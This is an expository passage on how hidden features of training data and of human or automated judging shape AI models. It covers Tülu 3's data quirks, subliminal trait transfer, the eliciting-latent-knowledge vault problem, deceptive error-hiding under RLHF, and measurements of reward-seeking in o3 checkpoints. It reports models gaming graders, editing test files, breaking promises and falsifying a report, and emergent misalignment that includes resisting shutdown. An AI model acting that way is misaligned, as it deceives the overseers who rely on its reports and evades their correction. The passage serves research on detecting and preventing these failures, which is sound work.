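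TURF doesn't adjust its counts for how common a cluster is overall, so an attribute that most prompts share could rank first for that reason alone. A high count is a reason to run an experiment, which can be as simple as adding the suspected trigger to new prompts. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23 per cent of prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other maths datasets. About two thirds of the responses in that dataset used sympy, a Python package. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these responses it has to make up the package's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary maths problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used sympy 50 per cent more often and its accuracy fell.

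### Removing the data

Changing the prompt shows that a model relies on a feature. To show that particular training examples caused that reliance, the researchers changed the examples and retrained the model.

Their main example comes from a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches Tülu 3 to push back against users. Around 250 of the prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correctly say that they did not. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. In those 250 examples, a question about when somebody invented something always comes with a false claim, just as location and shape always occur together in the stars and moons example.

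The researchers varied the number of these examples in the training data, and the number of added questions about real inventions, answered properly. Models denied fewer true inventions when the false ones were removed, and also when real ones were added. Every version still rejected over 90 per cent of false claims, so the correction preserved the intended behaviour. Removing the rest of the push-back dataset while keeping the invention questions lowered the rate of false denials further. The false denials therefore depended on a combination of data that could not be found by checking the invention questions alone.

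Another case, trivial but very clear, is that Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". Over 100,000 training examples contain this pattern, and 93 per cent of the answers to two-part problems end that way. When researchers trained a model on the data with the phrase removed, it never used the phrase.

These experiments establish the cause of a few behaviours in one family of models. They cover supervised fine-tuning and single questions, not long conversations or full training with reinforcement learning. Later reinforcement learning strengthened some of Tülu 3's habits and weakened others, and the researchers could not predict which. The habits they measured across model sizes appeared in the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, most consistently in the smallest.

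### Narrow training with broad effects

The unwanted behaviour in Tülu 3 resembled the training examples, but training on one narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on subjects absent from the data.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Betley and colleagues published in December 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 American bird names that John James Audubon used in *The Birds of America* in 1838 and that have since gone out of use. The model took on the persona of someone living in the 19th century, even in conversations that had nothing to do with birds. Betley and colleagues reported a much weaker effect in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

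The rules "give old names for birds" and "answer as a person of the 1830s would" require the same output on every training example, but almost any question about something other than birds can distinguish between them.

The same group had earlier shown that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it broadly *misaligned*, meaning that it behaved harmfully in ways its developers did not want. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists risky financial advice and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the criterion used to judge its work, as other narrow kinds of data that produce it. Why such narrow training generalises so broadly is still an open question, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

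Training a model on a narrow task doesn't always make it misaligned more broadly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was more severe in larger ones. The models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early avoided the problem and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. However, a developer would have to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop, and the task scores would not show that such testing was needed.

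### A preference for owls, transmitted by numbers

In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nature published their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

The experiment starts with two copies of the same model, a *teacher* and a *student*. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers in a strict format. Then they fine-tune the student on the remaining lists and ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

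Nature Asia's press release on the Nature paper, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that the student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

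Developers commonly train models on the output of other models, and they often filter that output to keep bad behaviour from spreading. These results suggest that filtering by meaning may not be enough. The traits in the study were simple, though. According to the paper, the mechanism is still unclear, and how more complex traits might spread needs further research.

### Why a shared starting point matters

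Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed on its preferences to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. If the numbers had contained a general hint of a preference, such as a liking for owls, any capable model should have been able to pick it up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also passed on preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

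A theorem in their paper explains part of this. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the training inputs are about.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights that gave it the trait. Let $J$ be the table of how much each output on the training task changes when each weight changes. For a small $\Delta$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference then changes the student's weights by

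$$\delta = \eta\, J^{T} J \Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive step size. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, multiply it by $\Delta$:

$$\Delta^{T}\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \geq 0.$$

A squared length is never negative, so the step cannot lead away from the teacher, and it leads towards the teacher whenever the trait has changed the outputs at all.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates how a student can pick up a teacher's liking for owls by learning to match its numbers. Suppose that the numbers a model writes depend on $a + b$, and that its liking for owls is $b$. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0, and the teacher's $b$ then rises to 1. Training the student to match the teacher's $a + b = 1$ raises both of the student's weights equally, to $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its numbers then match the teacher's exactly, and it has half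 the teacher's liking for owls. If the student were built differently, so that its liking for owls was $b - a$, the same training would lead to the same weights, but its liking for owls would still be 0.

When the two models start from different weights, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, and $J$ differs between them. The result is then no longer a square, so it can have either sign. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar result for the student's outputs instead of its weights, and it also depends on both models starting from the same weights.

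The theorem covers only the first training step, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined later steps in a small network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The students classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55 per cent over 100 runs, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

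At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improved the imitation with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they overlapped slightly on 78 per cent of steps. When the researchers removed this overlap, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10 per cent. The students still matched the spare outputs just as well, so monitoring only the imitation would not have shown which students had learned to read digits.

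### How robust the effect is

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in language models to a single direction in the model's internal activations. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, and a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers acquires a similar shift. Some of the changes the shift makes to the numbers are specific to that model, so imitating the same numbers need not produce anything related to owls in another model, whose concepts have different internal directions.

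Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is fragile. To save compute, LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. They trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of answers under the same prompt, 13 per cent with no system prompt and 1 per cent under a prompt that called it Qwen.

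This makes accidental transmission less likely than the headline results suggest, but the claim about LoRA is too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found that the effect can occur between models that do not share a starting point, though it is then usually very small. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and their original training data came in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points.

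### What an inspector of the data could have noticed

Some of Tülu 3's training examples are plainly bad. One answers a parent's question about encouraging a child to read with a short story about a boy called Alex, and an inspector would probably object to it. But the link between "elucidate" and code is not visible in any single example, and the denial that Watt invented the airplane is correct. Those patterns appear only in counts over the combined data, which are easy to make once somebody has thought of the word or the question format.

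An inspector who knew some ornithology could have recognised every answer in the bird-name data as out of date. It was harder to predict that training on them would affect conversations about other subjects.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people can predict a dataset's side effects by reading samples from it. Machine-learning researchers read samples from datasets with known side effects and chose, from a list of eight behaviours, one that each dataset would induce. Most datasets induced several of the behaviours, so a random choice would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right 63 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86 per cent of the time. Much of the model's score came from one answer, resisting shutdown, which was correct for about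 two thirds of the datasets. When only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to induce counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model scored 57 per cent, while random guessing would have scored 12.5 per cent.

An automated search selected these datasets partly because their hidden patterns were hard to spot, so inspectors may do better on ordinary data. But they would not normally have a list of eight behaviours to choose from. The problem also occurs in practice. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the deployed model less honest.

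Ordinary reading would not reveal the signal in the owl numbers. Cloud and colleagues looked through many examples and also tried language models as detectors, but neither method worked reliably. The signal is still in the data, and some of it can be quite simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their frequencies, and these still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. An inspector could have plotted those frequencies but would have seen no connection to owls.

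Someone who already suspects a trait can do better. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, take a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ and calculate how much more probable a model finds it under an instruction to have the trait than under neutral instructions:

$$G = \log P(r \mid \text{trait}, p) - \text{average of } \log P(r \mid \text{neutral}, p).$$

If the owl instruction makes a list of numbers 5 per cent more probable, $G$ is about 0.05. A value that small means nothing for one list, but it is noticeable as an average over thousands. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected value of $G$ is never negative when the data come from a teacher with the trait and that teacher scores them. The calculation requires access to the teacher or a closely related model, and an instruction that names the trait.

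The data's origin is easier to establish. The Nature paper suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and their training data as well as the models' behaviour. If a developer knows that one copy of a model wrote the numbers another copy will train on, they can test the first copy for unwanted traits or have an unrelated model write the numbers instead.

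## When the hidden factor is the overseer's own judgement

A model that learns from people's judgements can end up responding to the judge instead of the question, as Clever Hans did. In training, a model that predicts what people will approve does as well as one that gives true answers, and better whenever the judges are wrong. Developers can delete a phrase from the training data or crop a metal token out of an X-ray, but they can't remove the judge, because the model learns from the judgements.

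### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond from thieves. The system contains a predictor, which takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they like best. Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

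The predictor can get such a video right only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering, so the problem is to extract that information. The natural approach is to add a *reporter*, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train the reporter on situations that people fully understand, for example those where a weak AI operates the vault and tampers only in obvious ways. They hope it will also answer truthfully in situations that people don't understand.

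Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in a thief's bag. The *human simulator* ignores the predictor's inferences and uses the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

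| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and visible | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond stolen, theft visible | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Diamond stolen, video shows it in place | Stolen | Safe | Safe |

The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so no score on those cases can tell them apart. The overseer also has a harder problem than in the stars and moons example, where anyone can correctly label a star at the top left. Here, people would mislabel the input that distinguishes the reporters, shown in the last row, so adding cases like it to the training data would penalise the direct translator for giving correct answers.

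More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

### Better labels

Their method is a kind of game in which one player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. A single plausible failure rules out a proposal, because they want a training method that works however capable the model becomes. A counterexample therefore shows only that a proposal is not guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail.

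One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, and an observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, gets it right but would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

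AI assistants could help people understand more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that even if the assistants were honest and competent, a gap could remain between what people understand and what the predictor knows. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which adjusts a network without explaining anything. Turning its knowledge into science that people can follow might take far more computing power than training it did. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that the available computing power allows, and fail on whatever that person would not know.

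A third proposal skips the science and searches directly for the way of understanding the world that would best help people predict the videos. But it might not include everyday objects, so people who adopted it could predict a video and still be unable to say whether it showed a real diamond.

### Penalties on how the reporter works

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, developers could try to make training favour the one that computes its answers in the right way. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, because it needs only a sort of dictionary, whereas the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But only the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, the rule for counting the people in it may be longer than a description of how people think.

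A penalty on computing time has the same problem, but it looks more promising. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to reason from scratch for every question. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that this would give the translator a lasting advantage if the training questions were hard enough.

Developers could also penalise a reporter for relying on calculations that come late in the predictor's sequence. The predictor computes the video last, and the simulator needs the video, whereas the translator can stop as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is. The counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet settled.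 A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is settled would give a wrong answer sooner than the translator could give the right one.

Two further penalties rely on the simulator using so little of the predictor. It needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with almost any predictor, and developers could penalise reporters that work with too many. A bad reporter could escape this penalty by recognising the predictor it was trained with and giving nonsense answers for any other. Developers could also penalise inconsistency across inputs. If two situations are nearly the same but tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there is probably simulating a person. To escape this penalty, a bad reporter would have to pass every consistency test that people can apply, which might be harder than answering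 truthfully. Christiano and colleagues say their argument against this penalty is far from conclusive.

This argument is theoretical. It shows that a human simulator would fit the training data, but not that ordinary training would find one. That would depend partly on whether a network can more easily extract the state of the diamond or a viewer's opinion of it, and nobody knows which is easier in general. Christiano gave about even odds that a solution for the worst case exists.

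### Judges who see only part of what happened

The vault is an extreme case, but judges routinely miss things. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't read the web pages it drew on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does in such cases. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's attempts, an algorithm infers a reward function from the comparisons, and further training makes the model maximise that reward.

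In their model, a judge sees only some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief. The standard algorithm assumes that the judge saw everything. It therefore learns how good each attempt looks, not how good it is. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average value in the judge's eyes. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates its attempts, counting zero for attempts that the judge doesn't overestimate, and let $E^-(\pi)$ be the same for underestimates. Then

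$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

Training maximises the left-hand side. Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with the truly best policy and define two ways it can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained policy looks better to the judge, and the judge overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the judge underestimates the trained policy less, but its true value is lower. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

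They prove that if training selects a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, at least one of deceptive inflation and overjustification must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The selected policy has a lower $J$ but a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy, so by the equation its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. This requires a higher $E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower $E^-$, which is overjustification.

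Their main example is an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. The drivers are worth 1 point to the user and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. The judge reads only the log. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. The hidden failure is worth $1 - 5 - 1 = -5$ and stopping after the drivers is worth 1, so a judge who thinks the two equally likely values the attempt at $-2$. The table assumes that half of all attempts succeed.

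| | If CUDA installs | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors logged, true value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors logged, value to the judge | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors hidden, true value | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Errors hidden, value to the judge | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

Logging the errors is better, but the judge scores hiding them a full point higher, so training teaches the assistant to hide them. This happens even though the judge is not careless. A log that shows no errors could mean that none occurred or that they were hidden, and hiding them scores higher even if the judge only partly trusts the log.

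A more suspicious judge solves this problem but creates another. With these numbers, training selects honest logging once the judge puts the probability of a hidden failure above five in six. But suppose the judge puts it at 90 per cent and CUDA installs only one time in ten. The assistant should then stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. This judge, though, sees stopping as a probable cover-up and values it at $0.9 \times (-5) + 0.1 \times 1 = -4.4$. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth $-2.5$, and the judge values it correctly because everything is visible. Training therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail, because it shows that the assistant had nothing to hide. This behaviour is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues ran both cases with a simulated judge, and training selected the policies that the theory predicts.

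### Correcting for what the judge believes

If the algorithm had access to the judge's beliefs, it could attach the feedback to the events the judge thought had happened instead of the events that did happen. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their installation examples. In three of them the corrected algorithm found the truly best policy, though one of those successes was luck. In the fourth, the version with even odds in the table, it still learned to hide errors.

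A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the judge's comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with suppression and a correspondingly low value to success without it fits the feedback perfectly. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policies are optimal.

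It is also unrealistic to suppose that a judge has a probability in mind for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that a judge thinks in terms of a limited number of features. If $R_k$ is how much the judge values feature $k$, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $\epsilon_k$ is how strongly the judge believes it is present, then

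$$\text{true value} = \sum_k \lambda_k R_k, \qquad \text{judge's score} = \sum_k \epsilon_k R_k.$$

In one of their examples, a judge scores pieces of code without noticing that one has a security flaw. Since the judge believes that none of the code has a flaw, the scores contain no information about how bad a flaw would be. A reward function that favors insecure code fits the scores as well as one that penalizes it. The judge then scores another piece that matches the flawed one in every respect that matters, and this time notices the flaw. If the first piece gets 5 points and the second gets $-15$, a flaw must be worth $-20$, and the algorithm can correct the first score to $-15$ even though the judge still believes the first piece has no flaw.

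Lang and Forré prove that the true values can be recovered if every combination of features that could really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the judge has believed in at some point. The judge doesn't have to be right about any particular case.

Somebody has to supply the true features for this correction to work. Here, the algorithm had been told that the first piece of code contained a flaw, and a developer who knew that could have told the judge. Lang and Forré recognise that nobody can specify a judge's features and beliefs exactly. They prove that a richer model can replace the true one if it can express the same values and scores and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building this model from the internal representations of a large pretrained network, but have not tested the idea. It would bring back much of the vault problem, because it requires reading from a network what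 is actually true.

### Why reward-seeking looks like good behaviour

In much of today's training, a program grades the model's outputs. A language model that writes code may be rewarded when its code passes automated tests, and the text it was trained on usually includes a good deal about how such training works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that the model acts on as if it were true. A high score alone does not make a model reward-seeking. A game-playing agent that drives a boat in circles to collect points exploits a flaw in its reward, but it has no representation of a grader.

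As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way. The usual way to remove a shortcut is to add training examples on which it fails, but a model that correctly predicts the grader doesn't fail on any example the grader scores. It may also do well on safety tests, since those have graders too. Varied training may make such a model more likely, because predicting the grader works in every environment. The two models behave differently when the grader is absent or mistaken, which is when developers most need the model to act as intended.

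Some models write about their graders in their reasoning. In one hand-picked example, a user asks for an odd number, the accompanying data mention a grader that rewards even ones, and a late training version of OpenAI's o3 model decides to satisfy the grader. Reading the reasoning isn't enough to measure how often models act to satisfy a grader, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two training versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

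### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes about its grader and measure how much its behaviour changes. They give two reasons for not simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt. First, the preferences are invented and often implausible, such as a company's leadership insisting on a particular kind of quotation mark, so the model may not believe them. Second, a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test and respond to what it thinks the tester wants. When they tried this method, one model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice, so reward-seeking produced an answer that looked like loyalty to users.

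Instead they train the beliefs into the model under test. They write a description of a world in which the grader has a certain preference, and a language model expands it into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They then fine-tune the model on these documents. The documents describe only what the grader rewards, not how AI models respond, because otherwise the model might imitate the behaviour it had read about.

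At first they changed beliefs about one party at a time, and the results were misleading. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a well-intentioned model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. To rule this out, the final method sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and the leadership prefers the alternative, and a second copy learns the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use $f$, the measure is

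$$R_1 - R_2.$$

A model that always follows the grader scores 100 percentage points, one that always follows the leadership scores $-100$, and one that ignores both scores zero. The researchers often express the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate $R$ with $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. Most measurements use three coding-style choices with no right answer: two ways of building a list, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors.

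The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. When they set the grader against users, for instance, the grader-pleasing version showed a gap of 81 points in how it built lists. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers note that the original model already leaned that way and that this version had learned its role least well. The method did detect that training had moved it towards users. It therefore seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding whom a single version obeys.

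### What the o3 measurements found

The main results come from four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if later checkpoints had merely become more responsive to anything in the documents.

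Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the measurement with honesty. A model has to finish a programming task that requires a certain file-editing tool, but to get the access rights it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish the task. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

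| Checkpoint | Promises broken, grader rewards finishing | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure is based on about 300 attempts. In a second test, where a model has to falsify a regulatory report to succeed, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

The 9 per cent is also evidence of reward-seeking. In that condition, the late checkpoint kept its promise even though the leadership wanted the task finished. It was honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly dishonest when it believed otherwise. An overseer who tested it only under a grader that rewards honesty would have found it trustworthy.

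The percentages don't show how often the original checkpoints break promises, because fine-tuning on the documents itself changed their behaviour. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its level before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of who the documents said wanted it. The late checkpoint's rate was close to 87 per cent before fine-tuning, so learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make it noticeably more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it far less dishonest. The reliable result is the difference between the two copies and how much that difference grew during training.

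### Models trained to cheat

If the method measures reward-seeking, it should give high values for models that have learned to exploit their graders. Højmark and colleagues tested it on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had independently trained on programming tasks scored by automated tests. This version had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On the choice between two ways of building a list, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The documents never mentioned test files, so the model had apparently learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders as well as the specific trick of editing tests.

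A second model, Kimi K2.5, went from 2 points to 15 after the same kind of training. The smaller rise is consistent with Redwood's impression that Kimi had become less strongly reward-seeking. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company, so Kimi's figures are harder to compare with the others.

### How far the measurements reach

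The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. The results also come from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers considered other explanations for the rising gap, such as later checkpoints learning the documents better, or recalling them more often because they reasoned for longer, but found none adequate. If one set of documents was more convincing than the other, that could bias any one measurement, but it would not explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

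A low score on a new model would be harder to interpret than a high one, because it could mean either that the grader has little influence on the model's behaviour or that the model did not adopt the implanted beliefs. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and in some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had learned. Future models might also detect that the beliefs were implanted and hide how they would otherwise have acted. The method also compares only the parties that the researchers named. A model that follows its grader's preferences over those of users and the leadership might follow something else even more closely, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, and these comparisons would not reveal it.

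## Testing with inputs that separate the candidate features

Implanting opposite beliefs in two copies of a model takes thousands of documents and a round of fine-tuning. If the suspected feature is visible in the input, an overseer can simply edit the input and see whether the output changes. The original and the edited input form a *counterfactual pair*. Suppose a model approves a loan application but rejects an otherwise identical one that lacks a sentence about the applicant's religion. That is some evidence that the model relies on the sentence, but not strong evidence, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently twice. Testers therefore need many pairs.

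### Changing one thing and nothing else

The crudest edit removes part of the input. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small language model got 89.4 per cent of a standard dataset right. A model of the same design trained on the hypotheses alone got 61.6 per cent right. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent, and nobody can do the task properly without the premise, so the hypotheses must contain cues to the answer. This result doesn't show how far the ordinary model relies on those cues, because the hypothesis-only model had nothing else to use. Testers have to edit the ordinary model's inputs to find that out.

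It is hard to change one feature of an input without changing others. Suppose a tester adds "She volunteers at a Hindu temple" to a loan application. The new sentence also makes the application longer and presents the applicant as active in her community, and either change could affect the decision. Comparing this version with one that says "She volunteers at a Catholic church" removes both problems, but it measures the effect of naming one religion instead of another, not the effect of mentioning religion.

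### Searching for influences that a model does not mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test for yes-or-no decisions. Their pipeline doesn't need a list of suspected factors or, unlike SURF, a written rule for what counts as a bad answer. A program sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into ten groups by similarity and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the decisions on them, and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor, it writes one instruction for making the factor more prominent and another for removing it. Applying each instruction separately to the same application produces a pair.

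Another language model then discards factors whose edits also change something else. It discarded 42 per cent of the factors, so such edits are common. Its ratings were within one point of people's ratings in 80 per cent of cases, which suggests that some of these edits still passed. One edit that passed changed "Neil" to "Neila" to signal gender, but "Neila" is also a much rarer name.

The model under test decides on both versions of each application and writes out its reasoning. The researchers then apply McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that received different decisions. Suppose there are 2,500 pairs. In 224 of them the model approves only the version that mentions a minority religion, and in 131 it approves only the other version. The effect is the difference between these numbers as a share of all pairs, $(224 - 131)/2500 \approx 0.037$, or 3.7 percentage points. If religion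 had no influence, the 355 changed decisions would go either way with equal probability, like coin tosses. The test statistic measures how far they depart from an even split:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(224 - 131)^2}{224 + 131} \approx 24.$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5 per cent of tests, and a value this high in about one in a million. Without correction, a search through 100 irrelevant factors would therefore produce about five false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of factors. For 100 factors, this gives a threshold of 0.05 per cent each, which requires a statistic of about 12, and the religion sentence still passes easily.

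Detecting small effects takes a lot of data. With only 250 pairs and a split of 22 to 13, the effect would be about the same size, but the statistic would be 2.3, which is not significant even before the correction. The pipeline therefore starts with 20 applications from each group and doubles the number at each stage. It stops testing a factor early if the evidence is already very strong or if the factor is unlikely to reach significance, which saves about a third of the queries.

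McNemar's test detects only a net shift. If the sentence about religion helped 150 applicants and hurt 150 others, the statistic would be zero even though the sentence had changed 300 decisions.

Finally, the pipeline drops any factor that the model cites as a reason in more than 30 per cent of the pairs with different decisions, since an overseer could notice it by reading the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues call each remaining factor an *unverbalised bias*, using "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

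### What the search found

The researchers tested seven models, all from around 2025, on 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table lists some of the effects.

| Task | Model | Version that did better | Difference in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
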